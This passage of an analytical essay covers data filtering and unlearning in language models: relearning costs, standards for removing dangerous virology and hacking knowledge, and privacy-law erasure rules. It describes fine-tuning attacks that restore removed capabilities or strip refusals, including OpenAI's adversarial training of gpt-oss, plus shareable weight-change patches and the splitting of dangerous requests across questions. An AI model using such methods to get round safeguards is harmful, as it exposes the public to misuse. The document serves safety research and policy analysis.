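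Restoring the skill took far less training as the models improved. When a 64-million-parameter chess model had trained on 97 million tokens, it needed 10.9% of the tokens a new model needs to learn to answer check. After 193 million tokens it needed 0.9%, and after 644 million it needed 0.25%.

Marosi and Antal found a rule that roughly predicts this. Take an ordinary model that is equally good at predicting the rest of the game, and see how far it has passed the finish line of 60%. Let s be the gap, measured in log odds. Once the ordinary model has passed the line, the cost in chess is about

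cost ≈ 0.30 × 10^(−1.12s),

as a share of the tokens a new model needs. If the ordinary model puts 75% of its probability on legal replies, s is 0.7 and the cost is about 5%. If it puts 90% there, s is 1.8 and the cost is about 0.3%. In web text the cost fell at a similar rate, and in SMILES, a notation that writes molecules as strings of characters, it fell more slowly.

Facts also became easier to restore, although they might seem harder to infer from other data. Marosi and Antal withheld the training signal for countries' capitals from two 7-billion-parameter models. From the last checkpoint, after only about 3.4 billion tokens of training, the models learned the capitals with 1.8% and 1.1% of the tokens ordinary models had needed. From the previous checkpoint, they needed 11% and 12%. In one of the models, a shuffled list of capitals took 12 times as many tokens to learn as the true list.

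The other trend, that filtered models fall further behind as they grow, comes from a second relation. Let f be the share of check positions that count towards the training loss, and compare models that predict the rest of the game equally well. In any one position, the odds that the model prefers a legal reply to an illegal one are about

odds(f) = f × odds(1) + (1 − f) × odds(0).

Here odds(1) is for a model trained on every reply to check, and odds(0) is for one trained on none. As the chess models improved, odds(0) fell from about 13% to 1.4% of odds(1). General progress helped both models, but it helped the one trained on every reply much more. The relation held for chess and the capitals without adjustment, but the other skills needed extra fitted parameters.

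It also shows why small leaks in a filter matter more for good models. If a filter misses 3% of the material, the filtered model's odds early in training rise only slightly, from 13% of the ordinary model's to about 16%. Late in training they rise from 1.4% to 4.4%, about three times the level with a perfect filter. Small chess models trained with 3% of the replies left in also needed only a quarter as much training to finish learning the skill as models trained with none.

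A model's score before the attack is a poor guide to how easily it can be taught. Marosi and Antal compared pairs of models that scored close to the bottom to see whether the score could predict which of the two would be easier to teach. Predictions based on the score were right for 53% of pairs, barely better than chance, while those based on the gap s were right for 85%. A developer therefore can't tell from a low score on virology questions alone whether a filtered model would be easy or hard to teach.

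Most attackers may not even need to train the model themselves. Marosi and Antal recorded how the weights changed when a chess model learned to respond to check, and added the same change to later checkpoints from the same training run. Those checkpoints gained the skill without further training, but the change had no effect on models from other runs. If dangerous virology worked the same way, one person could do the training and publish the weight change as a small patch, which might keep working on later versions the developer trained from the same weights.

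### Never taught, or taught and then unlearned

Even so, a model that never had a skill is usually harder to teach than one that has lost it. Marosi and Antal compared the two kinds of chess model when both gave legal replies the same probability. The models never trained in the skill needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens to reach the target. With SMILES strings they needed 4 to 11 times as many. On English grammar the difference was much smaller, from 0.8 to 2.7 times, partly because unlearning had removed less of that skill.

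The two kinds of model also behaved differently when training resumed on ordinary chess with no replies to check. Marosi and Antal measured the share of probability on legal and king-exposing moves that went to the legal ones. The resumed training brought the skill back in models that had unlearned it by gradient ascent, raising the share to 81–91% within 12 steps. In models that had never had the training signal, the share moved by less than three percentage points.

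A rebound like this is good evidence that the skill had survived, but the lack of one is weaker evidence that it hadn't. For example, after Marosi and Antal used a method like RMU to remove the skill from SMILES models, some stayed at 9% or less through another 240 steps.

### A model that is harder to teach than the reference

A developer can leave the data out and also use some of the filtered documents to train the model against the subject. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, removed the most medical documents, which made up 20% of the tokens, and pretrained on the rest. After every 50 ordinary steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on the most clearly medical of the removed documents, which made such text less probable. This added about 2% to the compute.

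They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers from the PubMed archive until it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. The table shows how many tokens this took, in millions.

| Parameters | Document filter | Token filter | Document filter, then RMU | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
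| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

If we use the document-filtered model in place of the never-trained one, the largest DETER model has a relearning ratio of about 20. It predicted general text almost as well as the unfiltered model, so a broken model doesn't explain the high ratio, though it got somewhat worse at biology, the closest subject that Glarou and Jaggi wanted to keep.

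The DETER model would fail a test of indistinguishability, because before the attack it assigned far lower probability to the right answers to medical questions than the filtered model did. It had also trained on the medical documents, though in reverse, so a patient whose record was among them could fairly object that her record had shaped the model. The filtered model is better for her, but the DETER model is better for someone worried about pathogens.

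The advantage is large as a ratio but small in practice. The 2.09 million tokens are 0.010% of the number used in pretraining. On the chip assumed earlier, the attack would take about a minute instead of three seconds. Glarou and Jaggi also continued the attack well past the point where the models predicted PubMed as well as the unfiltered one did. By the end, the token-filtered models did about as badly on medical questions as the DETER models, although the document-filtered ones had recovered more. The experiments show that a model can be harder to teach than a filtered one, but they cover only medicine and models of up to about a billion parameters, with one pretraining run for each, so they don't show how much harder a large model would be to teach.

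### Three hundred million tokens or a hundred thousand?

O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted 305 million tokens of fine-tuning, while Glarou and Jaggi reversed the effect of a document filter with 0.10 million tokens. The models differ in size by a factor of about seven, which seems far too little to explain a roughly 3,000-fold difference in tokens.

Much of the gap probably arises because the two papers tested for different things. O'Brien and colleagues asked for facts, such as which mutations appeared when a strain of bird flu spread through the air between mammals. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts the next token of a medical paper. A good part of that depends on vocabulary, phrasing and how such papers are organised, which a model can pick up from a few dozen examples without learning many facts.

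Marosi and Antal measured one model's recovery in two ways and found that its ability to predict terms from the programming language Rust recovered long before its ability to write Rust programs that compile. They trained the 7-billion-parameter model on data with only 3% of the usual text about Rust, then returned it to unfiltered data. After 9.4 million tokens, it had closed half of the gap in predicting Rust terms. But only 20% of the Rust programs it wrote compiled after 126 million tokens, compared with 18% at the start. After 500 million tokens, 37% compiled, close to the 41% for the model trained only on unfiltered data. Rust made up only about 0.2% of the returned text, so an attacker who trained on Rust alone would need far fewer tokens.

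Another explanation, from Marosi and Antal, is that the attack on the 6.9-billion-parameter models was small for their size. It used 305 million tokens, or 0.055% of the pretraining data, while Rathi and Radford's figure ranged up to 0.2%. That may be part of the answer, but it can't be all of it, because the 0.10 million tokens that undid Glarou and Jaggi's filter are only about 0.0005% of that model's pretraining data.

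How much of a capability an attacker can restore also depends on their training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) examines 3-billion-parameter models that process protein sequences instead of English. Filtering lowered the rank correlation between the model's predictions and viral assay results by 0.116. Fine-tuning on a mixture of viral and other assays closed part of the gap, but the filtered model remained 0.063 behind an unfiltered model given the same fine-tuning. When the filtered model was first trained on the withheld sequences, no measurable gap remained.

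The percentages also have different denominators. In the chess experiments, 0.10–0.78% is a share of the tokens a new model needs to learn one skill, while Rathi and Radford's 0.2% is a share of all their model's training data. Neither figure can be converted into a number of virology papers.

Comparisons within a single experiment avoid most of these problems. They show fairly consistently that a model never trained on the data is harder to teach than an unlearned one, though DETER shows that other models can be harder to teach than either. The amount of training needed depends on the task. Predicting text takes very little, and answering questions about particular facts may take hundreds of millions of tokens. Nobody has measured how much a model needs before it can help someone with a real virology experiment.

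Dangerous virology probably includes both facts that a model has to be taught and skills that it can mostly pick up from general biology. A model can't infer the exact conditions in a rare protocol, so filtering the training data should withhold them fairly well. But ordinary biology teaches most of what a model needs to find the mistake in a failed experiment. Skills like that should take less data to add as models improve. A developer could then report a relearning ratio of 1 for every new model, even if each one needed fewer papers than the last to learn the skill.

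## Which standard fits dangerous dual-use knowledge?

The same knowledge of virology can help people make pathogens or vaccines, and a program's owner can use an account of how to break into it to find what needs repair. A developer who removes such dual-use knowledge wants to prevent the harmful use, so the standard for removal depends on how an attacker can access the model.

### A hosted model

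An attacker who can only send prompts to a hosted model gets only its replies, so non-disclosure is the standard that matters. The standard should apply to the whole service, including the filters and any search tool.

Making a model match one never trained on the dangerous knowledge would add little protection, because the model could still use papers that a user pastes in or that it finds on the web. A tester should therefore attach papers to some prompts and let the model search. Lacking the knowledge may still slow the model down a little. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, note that human experts are better than novices at finding answers in their field on the web, but they know of no direct test of whether the same is true of large models.

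Testing single replies isn't enough either. An attacker can split a dangerous request into harmless-looking questions, ask them on different days and put the answers together, so the developer has to monitor accounts as well as messages. Attackers can also use an open-weight model to look for weaknesses in a similar closed one, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out.

xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) describes protections of this kind. xAI pretrained the model on a general collection of data, trained it to refuse certain requests and put filters on the inputs to its service. These measures can support a claim of non-disclosure, but they are no evidence of indistinguishability or relearning resistance.

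### A hosted model that customers can fine-tune

Some developers let customers fine-tune a hosted model, which customers can use to override its safeguards (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*). Relearning resistance matters here too, but the developer controls how much fine-tuning a customer can do. If the service accepts at most 20 million tokens of training data and restoring the capability takes 25 million, a customer can't restore it through that service.

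Checking the customer's data for virology would miss some attacks. Tse and colleagues cite an experiment in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples undid unlearning. The developer should therefore repeat its non-disclosure test on the fine-tuned model before serving it, and keep the output filters running. With those precautions, the model only needs to resist as much training as the service permits.

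### An open-weight release

Anyone can train an open-weight model however they like. The relearning ratio is useful for comparing removal methods, but it is a poor basis for deciding whether to release the weights, because a model with a ratio of 1 may still learn the dangerous knowledge with very little training. Safety policies often require instead that the model stay below an absolute danger threshold after the strongest feasible fine-tuning.

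Let B be the largest budget the developer expects an attacker to have. Let K(M, B) be the highest score on a test of dangerous capability to which any method within that budget can bring model M. If L is the danger threshold, the model meets the limit when

K(M, B) < L.

In the notation for relearning cost, this is the same as C(M, L) > B. Researchers who study relearning usually set the target near the model's score before unlearning, or near the score of an ordinary model. Here the target is L, which depends on how much help would let somebody do serious harm. A weak model can therefore meet the limit with nothing removed, while a strong model can fail it even if the developer filtered the training data perfectly, because it may work out the dangerous part from the rest of what it learned.

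Choosing B means deciding who the attacker is. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users with published jailbreaks, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and well-resourced actors with about as much computing power as the model's developer. They stress that these groups interact, since a professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. B should therefore reflect the best-equipped group that might publish a modified model, even if the typical downloader could not afford the training.

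A second comparison in safety policy is marginal risk, which is what the model adds to the help attackers can already get from other models and the web. In the same notation it is roughly

K(M, B) − K(A, B),

where A is the best alternative already available. Suppose the danger threshold is 80 points. If the best open model can reach 85 after fine-tuning and a new one can reach 86, the new model fails the absolute limit but adds almost nothing, and withholding it would protect few people. If the best open model can reach only 40 and the new one can reach 75, the new model passes the limit but gives attackers a great deal they didn't have.

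Marginal risk has a serious weakness when developers use it alone, because small increases add up. If the best open model starts at 50 and every developer accepts a four-point increase as small, eight releases bring open models to 82, though no single decision looked dangerous. The absolute limit would have stopped the last release.

### Stolen weights

The absolute limit also suits stolen weights, but the budget B should be higher than for most people who download open models, because anyone who can steal a model from a well-defended company probably has money and expertise. But a thief who keeps the weights gives the capability to only one group, and a government with its own virologists may gain little from a model's virology. The danger is much greater if the thief publishes the weights.

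Removing a dangerous capability from a hosted model's weights would reduce the harm someone could do by stealing them, even if users of the service saw no difference.

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* holds that suppression is enough for copyrighted text but that hazardous knowledge needs "true forgetting", by which it means matching a model retrained without the material. It finds no method that reliably achieves this. That standard seems too strict for a hosted model, where only the replies matter, and too weak for an open-weight model, because an attacker who has papers containing the removed knowledge can still teach it to the model.

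### OpenAI's attack on its own model

OpenAI applied both the absolute limit and marginal risk before it released its two open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI considered whether an attacker could fine-tune the larger model to reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, and whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. In biology, High means that a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get otherwise.

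Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) carried out the attack at OpenAI in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed an attacker who has technical experts, good training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but can't build a comparable model from scratch. By comparison, about a hundred dollars is enough to undo many safeguards in academic experiments.

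They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good attempts at tasks. They first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without harming its general ability. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and gave it biology questions, including those from WMDP. Early trials had shown that its largest shortfall against human experts was in finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so they had another OpenAI model, o3, insert errors into published protocols and trained gpt-oss to find them.

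For the absolute limit, Wallace and colleagues compared the result with o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below High. For marginal risk, they compared it with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Biology test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten laboratory knowledge | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
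| Errors in published protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long answers on making biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
| Faults in unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better |

The fine-tuned model remained below the expert baseline at finding faults in protocols. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four further tests with OpenAI. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

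For cybersecurity, the training used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which a player breaks into a system to find a hidden string. The model's score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, by less than the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In simulated networks, where an attack takes a series of steps, no model succeeded without hints. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b had not reached High in either field.

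That conclusion depends on how strong the attack was. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and their tools simple, and they didn't retrain the model on the documents that OpenAI had filtered out. A better attack might have reached a higher score, so their result is a lower bound on K. They probably overestimate marginal risk, though, because they fine-tuned gpt-oss but not its open-weight rivals, which could presumably have improved too.

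Removing biology data seems to have contributed little to the result. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology from the pretraining data and cut several biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way. After both models were given the same training to stop them refusing, gpt-oss was about as good at biology as its general ability would predict. It stayed under the limit mostly because its general ability was too low. The margin was small, since OpenAI was already treating a newer hosted system, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology.

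Few developers seem to have followed OpenAI's example. In 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported testing it with adversarial fine-tuning before release. Tse and colleagues recommend treating such tests as a necessary step. But there is no settled way to run them, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes rigorously estimating a model's worst-case behaviour under tampering as an unsolved problem.

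### What developers claim

OpenAI claims that fine-tuning doesn't bring gpt-oss to High capability. This is a claim about an absolute limit, not about removal. Halving the biology data doesn't produce a model that was never trained on that material, and OpenAI didn't measure how much text it would take to teach the filtered material back.

Claims about filtering are hard to compare. Casper and colleagues complain that model cards often leave out how much data the developer filtered and how much compute it used to do so. Without those figures, "we filtered hazardous data" could mean that the developer removed a whole subject or a few websites.

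The Chinese company Z.ai made a claim about its procedure for releasing GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that came out in August 2026. According to Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Z.ai, the company cited dual-use risks and opened access in stages. Vetted security partners tested the model first, then Z.ai offered hosted access, and it published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations. This claim meets none of the three standards for removal, but the evaluations could support a claim about an absolute limit if they included fine-tuning attacks.

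*Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing an MIT Technology Review article, reports that Anthropic later argued that GLM-5.3 poses a major cyberattack risk because anyone can download and modify it. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with Z.ai's, so both companies have a commercial interest in whether this argument is accepted. For its own models, Anthropic relies on screening users' queries for signs of hacking or biological weapons and on closing accounts, which is non-disclosure applied to a service.

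Amazon released the weights of its model Ergo on 1 December 2026. Amazon (2026) promotes Ergo's speed, cost and customers' freedom to adapt it with their own data, and publishes its test scores beside those of seven other open-weight models, including Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mistral Large 4. Coding and science scores can't support a removal claim about any of these models, because a model could score well with or without knowledge of hazardous virology.

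Such a claim could refer to Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework*. The framework sets "Critical Capability Thresholds", including one for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and requires safeguards for any model that reaches a threshold. Users can remove most safeguards from an open-weight model, so the relevant claim for a model like Ergo would be that it stays below the threshold after an attacker has fine-tuned it.

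### Why hacking is harder to remove than virology

Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, argue that unlearning is better suited to removing particular data than to controlling capabilities. A capability comes from combining many pieces of knowledge, most of them harmless. A model that has unlearned how to exploit a security flaw might work it out again from basic programming knowledge, and one that has unlearned a route to a dangerous chemical might find another.

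They also point out that the danger depends on who is asking. A detailed description of a software flaw is useful to the team that has to fix it and to an intruder, and unlearning the description takes it away from both.

Barez and colleagues based much of this on argument rather than experiment, but later work supports it. The chess models, for example, learned most of what makes a good reply to check without any training signal from such replies. The argument undermines any claim that removing documents removes the capability they describe. It is less of a problem for an absolute limit, because the tester measures what the model can do after fine-tuning, wherever the skill came from.

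The problem is worse for hacking than for virology, and the attack on gpt-oss helps explain why. Most of the model's failures in cybersecurity were general, such as misjudging time limits, mishandling its tools and giving up on promising approaches too soon. Even after training with a browser, it didn't try to browse in 74% of its attempts, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4%. The model mainly lacked competence as an agent, rather than facts about hacking, so filtering out hacking texts would have left the main obstacle unchanged.

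Developers work hard to remove that obstacle, because the same competence makes a model a better programmer. On DeepSWE, one of the agent coding tests Amazon reports, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9% and Ergo 74.2%, ahead of OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra at 71.2%. Coding and hacking are different skills, and the best closed models remain well ahead on several other tests in the same comparison. Still, the poor cybersecurity results of 2025 are a bad guide to what an attacker could get from an open-weight model now.

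Information mattered more in biology, where most of gpt-oss's gains came from ending refusals and from the browser. This is encouraging for filtering, which can keep rare facts out of a model, but it also suggests that filtering protects best when those facts are hard to find online. Casper and colleagues think the evidence so far suggests that filters last when they cover a whole scientific or engineering field, but not a niche topic or a tendency such as toxicity. They consider it an open question whether filtering can limit offensive hacking without harming defensive work.

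### What defenders lose

A filter that covers a whole field deprives many people of useful knowledge. The developer of a hosted model can still offer an unfiltered version to vaccine researchers and security teams, but a developer who publishes weights can't choose who uses them.

The loss affects the people for whom open weights are most useful. Tse and colleagues list security teams that run a model on their own machines to look for flaws and respond to attacks, and organisations whose sensitive data can't leave the premises. A hospital laboratory with confidential samples may be unable to use a hosted model, so a special version offered only through the developer's service wouldn't replace what the filter removed.

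Removing dangerous knowledge can also make a model less safe to use. Barez and colleagues warn that a model without a detailed understanding of security flaws might miss them in new settings, so a programmer who relies on it could write less secure software. Safeguards depend on some of the same knowledge, since a model can hardly recognise a dangerous request about a pathogen if it knows nothing about pathogens. Safety researchers also need a model that has hazardous knowledge to study how models store it or how to suppress it.

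How much these losses matter depends on the subject. Few people need the exact conditions for making a virus spread more easily, and those who do can usually get them elsewhere, but nearly everyone who maintains software needs to know how it fails. The case for removal is therefore stronger for a narrow set of biological facts than for cybersecurity, even before considering the technical difficulty of removal.

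### What a delay is worth

Open models trail the best closed ones by only a few months, according to the article summarised in *Media Monitor*. If one developer removes virology from an open-weight model and another releases an equally good model six months later with the virology intact, an attacker can wait for the second model. Even without a competing release, removal becomes less effective over time because improved models need fewer examples to learn a missing skill, so on this view it only delays an attacker.

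Delay can still be useful, however. Tse and colleagues make the danger threshold depend partly on how well society can withstand an attack. One example they give is requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to check what their customers order. Instructions for using genetic material are less dangerous if an attacker can't buy it, so a model that is too risky to release this year could be acceptable once the checks are in place. They add the condition that defences must improve faster than open models do, and a delay does little good if nobody uses it to prepare.

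The argument from competitors also assumes that a competitor will release the capability. This becomes true if every developer releases it because they expect someone else to. But if most developers of strong open-weight models keep the material out, an attacker may have to wait much longer than six months, and a developer who leaves it in adds a lot of marginal risk.

A short delay probably helps most in cybersecurity, where a company can repair a flaw within days of learning about it. But removing a capability works badly there, so the delay has to come from the timing of the release, as when Z.ai let security partners test GLM-5.3 before it published the weights. In biology, filtering can keep some dangerous facts out of a model, but new vaccines and checks on DNA orders can take years, so a filter that holds for a few months gives defenders much less time than they need.

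## What does privacy law ask for when it orders erasure?

Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to erasure, often called the right to be forgotten. A person can require a company to erase their personal data if the company no longer needs it or processed it unlawfully. They can also require erasure if they withdraw the consent the company relied on, or if they object to the processing and the company has no overriding reason to continue. The right has exceptions, including for freedom of expression, legal claims and some research.

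Hutson, Whitney and Conrad (2026) point out in *Forget Me Not?* that lawmakers wrote such rights with databases in mind. An AI developer can easily search its stored training data for pages about a person and delete them. Whether it must also do something about the model depends on whether the model itself contains personal data.

Personal data is any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Under Recital 26, an explanatory paragraph that precedes the GDPR's articles, a person is identifiable if the company or anyone else could identify them by means they are reasonably likely to use, considering cost, time and available technology. If nobody could identify the person this way, the information is anonymous and the GDPR doesn't apply to it. A person therefore can't demand erasure from an anonymous model, though they can still demand it from the dataset.

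### Does a model contain personal data?

The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection, in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), concluded that language models don't store personal data. A model receives the name Mia Müller, for example, as the tokens "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". Training teaches it that "ller" often follows "Mü", which is a fact about German, not about any particular woman. The commissioner contrasted this with identifiers that the EU's Court of Justice has treated as personal data, such as IP addresses and vehicle identification numbers, which point to one person or one person's property. Denmark's regulator had taken a similar view in 2023, when it compared a model to a statistical report.

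On this view, people can ask for erasure of a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but not of anything in the model. A company can also lawfully use a model that another company trained unlawfully. The commissioner still expects companies to take precautions against extraction, such as filters.

The argument from tokens would also apply to a word processor, which stores Mia Müller's name as separate characters that each identify nobody, yet a saved letter about her is obviously personal data. The test should be whether someone can get the information back out. For most people who appear once or twice in a huge dataset, the commissioner is probably right that the model has kept only general patterns. That is much less likely to be true of someone whose details appeared on hundreds of pages.

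The commissioner also argues that extracting training data takes expertise and time, and that attackers usually need the original dataset to tell a memorised record from an invented one. An attack may also break German law, which matters because the Court of Justice counts a means of identification only if it is lawful and doesn't take disproportionate effort. This argument is reasonable for bulk extraction from a hosted model. But someone who wants one woman's address can check the model's answer by going there, and someone running an open-weight model on their own computer probably isn't gaining unauthorised access to anything.

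The Swiss law firm VISCHER takes a middle position in *Language models with and without personal data*. It treats the prompt as the means of identification, so whether a model's weights count as personal data depends on how likely people are to use a prompt that identifies someone in a particular application. The same weights might then be personal data in a public chatbot but not in a program that only sorts invoices.

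### What an anonymous model has to withstand

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, says in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that regulators should decide case by case whether a model is anonymous. It says a model's parameters can "absorb" personal data even though they look nothing like the original text. A model built to give out personal data, such as one fine-tuned to imitate a particular person's voice, is never anonymous.

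Any other model is anonymous only if two likelihoods are insignificant for every person in the training data: that somebody extracts their personal data directly from the model, and that somebody obtains it through queries, intentionally or not. Suppose the data covers a million people and an attack recovers the records of 20. The average rate is only 0.002%, but the model isn't anonymous, because the attack works on those 20.

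The EDPB also tells regulators to consider direct access to the model and the chance that it leaks. An output filter alone therefore can't make a model anonymous if an outsider is reasonably likely to obtain the weights. Regulators may demand more testing of a model open to the public than of one that only employees can use, and they shouldn't just take a company's word that its model is anonymous.

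This is closest to non-disclosure of the three standards for removal, but the test has to cover people who hold the weights as well as people who send prompts. It also has to cover some fine-tuning attacks. Deeb and Roger brought back hidden facts by training a model on other facts, and if an attacker could recover a patient's record that way with little effort, the model wouldn't be anonymous. Training the model on a copy of the record wouldn't count, since the attacker would learn nothing new.

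A model can pass the anonymity test and still differ from one that never saw the record. It may have learned a little grammar from a woman's forum posts, for example, without anyone being able to connect that grammar with her. Some traces of influence do matter, since the EDPB mentions membership inference, which could reveal that she was in a clinic's patient data. But erasure under Article 17 applies to personal data, and influence that nobody can reasonably link to a person is no longer personal data. Researchers who treat indistinguishability as the legal standard are therefore probably demanding more than the GDPR requires.

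### What regulators can order

When a developer has trained a model unlawfully, the EDPB says regulators can fine the developer, restrict its processing for a time or order it to erase the part of the dataset that it processed unlawfully. If erasing that part isn't possible, they can order it to erase the whole dataset, the model, or both. The order has to be proportionate, so regulators should weigh the risk to people, the seriousness of the breach, the amount of data and what is technically and financially feasible. They can take into account that the developer could retrain the model instead. They can order erasure even when nobody has asked for it.

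The EDPB also expects a company that deploys someone else's model to check where the training data came from and whether a regulator or court has found that the developer broke the law. But if the developer has made the model anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to its later operation, and any unlawful training doesn't make that operation unlawful.

The EDPB mentions unlearning and output filters when discussing "legitimate interest" rather than erasure. A company can process personal data without consent on this basis if the rights of the people concerned don't outweigh its interest. Unlearning and filters are among the extra measures that may help the company pass this test. The EDPB warns against confusing these measures with what the law already requires, so a developer can't cite the opinion as authority that a filter satisfies Article 17.

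Bogen and colleagues note that lawyers are still debating whether Article 17 covers trained models at all, though machine-learning papers often assume it does. They consider it an extreme reading that one person's request could require a developer to erase a whole model when the developer also trained it on data about thousands of other people.

In February 2025, France's data protection regulator, the CNIL, issued practical guidance accepting that cost or practical difficulty can sometimes justify refusing a request that concerns a trained model. When a developer must act, the CNIL said it would consider what solutions are reasonably available and could be flexible about deadlines. This gives developers more room than a strict duty to retrain would, but they can't dismiss a request just because it concerns a model.

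### A proposed rule for sensitive data

The EU may soon amend the GDPR to specify what erasure requires of AI companies, at least for health data and other sensitive categories. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Under the wording reproduced by the Council of European Dentists (2026), a company that finds sensitive data in its training data or model, despite precautions, must remove it. If removal would take disproportionate effort, the company must instead keep the data from being used to produce outputs and from being disclosed or made available to third parties.

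The Commission's main example of disproportionate effort, which the law firm Pinsent Masons quotes, is having to re-engineer a model to remove memorised data. This is close to the normal case for large language models, because the dependable way to remove a record is to retrain the model without it. Companies would therefore rarely have to do more than suppress the data. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital-rights groups, objects that the rule would let sensitive data stay in AI systems.

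The exception would also reward poor preparation. A developer who had split the training data among many separate models, as SISA does, would have to remove a record because doing so would take only modest effort, while a developer who had not could claim that removal was disproportionate and install a filter instead.

The exception might help open-weight developers less than it seems. If the weights still hold a patient's diagnosis and people can extract it, publishing them arguably makes the diagnosis available to third parties. The developer would then have to remove the diagnosis or keep the model private.

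None of this is law yet. The EU's member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), from the German news site KIberblick, reports that the position keeps the rule that companies must delete sensitive data or, where that isn't technically possible, suppress it. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, after which Parliament and the member states have to agree on a text.

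The member states rejected the Commission's proposal to establish that data isn't necessarily personal even if someone could use it to identify an individual, as White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The change would have made it easier for a developer to argue that its model contains no personal data. The member states kept the existing definition, which the EDPB had also defended.

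Another proposed article would let companies rely on legitimate interest to develop and run AI. The privacy group noyb, in *AI* (2026), argues that the article would make this processing lawful almost automatically. KIberblick reads the text as still requiring companies to weigh their interests against people's rights. If noyb is right, people could seldom demand erasure on the ground that training was unlawful, and would have to rely mostly on their right to object. The law firm Osborne Clarke lists an unconditional right to object among the safeguards in the Commission's proposal. The member states' text refers to the existing right in Article 21, which noyb describes as an opt-out in specific cases.

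### Deleting the whole model

The United States has no general federal right to erasure, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer-protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In several settlements, it has required companies to delete models built on wrongly obtained data.

In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled with Everalbum, the company behind a photo-storage app. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had misled users about facial recognition and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. The company had to delete those photos and the models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos and videos. WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, accepted similar terms in 2022 over an app that had collected children's data without proper parental consent. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid also accepted similar terms in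 2023 over facial recognition in its shops.

Model deletion is stricter than any unlearning standard because the company also loses what the model learned from lawfully obtained data. Suppose a company obtained 2% of its training photos wrongly. An unlearning standard that requires the model to match one never trained on those photos still lets the company keep everything learned from the other 98%. Deleting the model removes that as well, along with any general skill that came partly from the wrongly obtained photos. Deletion also doesn't require anyone to decide how close the match must be or work out how much the 2% contributed.

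The company may then train a new model on the photos it was entitled to use. The new model will never have been trained on the other photos, so the order is more severe because the company must pay to train again and go without a product in the meantime. Deletion doesn't determine what the replacement can reveal about people, and an order that covers only the original model would miss another model trained on its outputs. Someone also has to confirm that the company kept no copies, which is difficult for an outsider.

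Under the EDPB's approach, a developer that trained a model unlawfully but then made it anonymous may be able to keep using it, although a regulator can still impose measures for the original breach. The FTC's orders, by contrast, didn't depend on whether anyone could extract a face from the model. They took away what the company had gained, which also deters other companies from doing the same.

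Deleting a general-purpose language model trained on billions of documents would be hard to justify over a few records. Hutson and colleagues argue that the remedy should depend on the seriousness of the harm or unlawful use, ranging from targeted unlearning to deletion of the whole model. Deletion seems to fit best where most of the model's value came from wrongly obtained data, or where the company took the data deliberately.

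### California's answer

*Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* (Bloomberg Tax, August 2024) reported that Hamburg's view had intensified an international debate. A month later, California took the opposite view in an amendment to the California Consumer Privacy Act. The amendment, in force since January 2025, specifies that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including AI systems that can output it.

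The amendment makes the status of an AI system depend on its outputs, so the nearest standard is non-disclosure. It leaves some doubt about whether a filter is enough. A filter is part of a hosted system, so a developer could argue that the system as a whole is no longer capable of outputting a customer's address. A prompt that got past the filter would be good evidence against that argument.

California's right to deletion is narrower than Europe's in other respects. It covers information that a business collected from the consumer, and the law excludes much publicly available information. A Californian can ask a developer to delete her conversations with its chatbot, but probably not a newspaper article about her that the developer copied from the web. The state's regulations also let a business comply by de-identifying or aggregating the information, and a developer might claim that training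 already does this. The amendment makes that claim hard to defend if the system can still give out the consumer's details.

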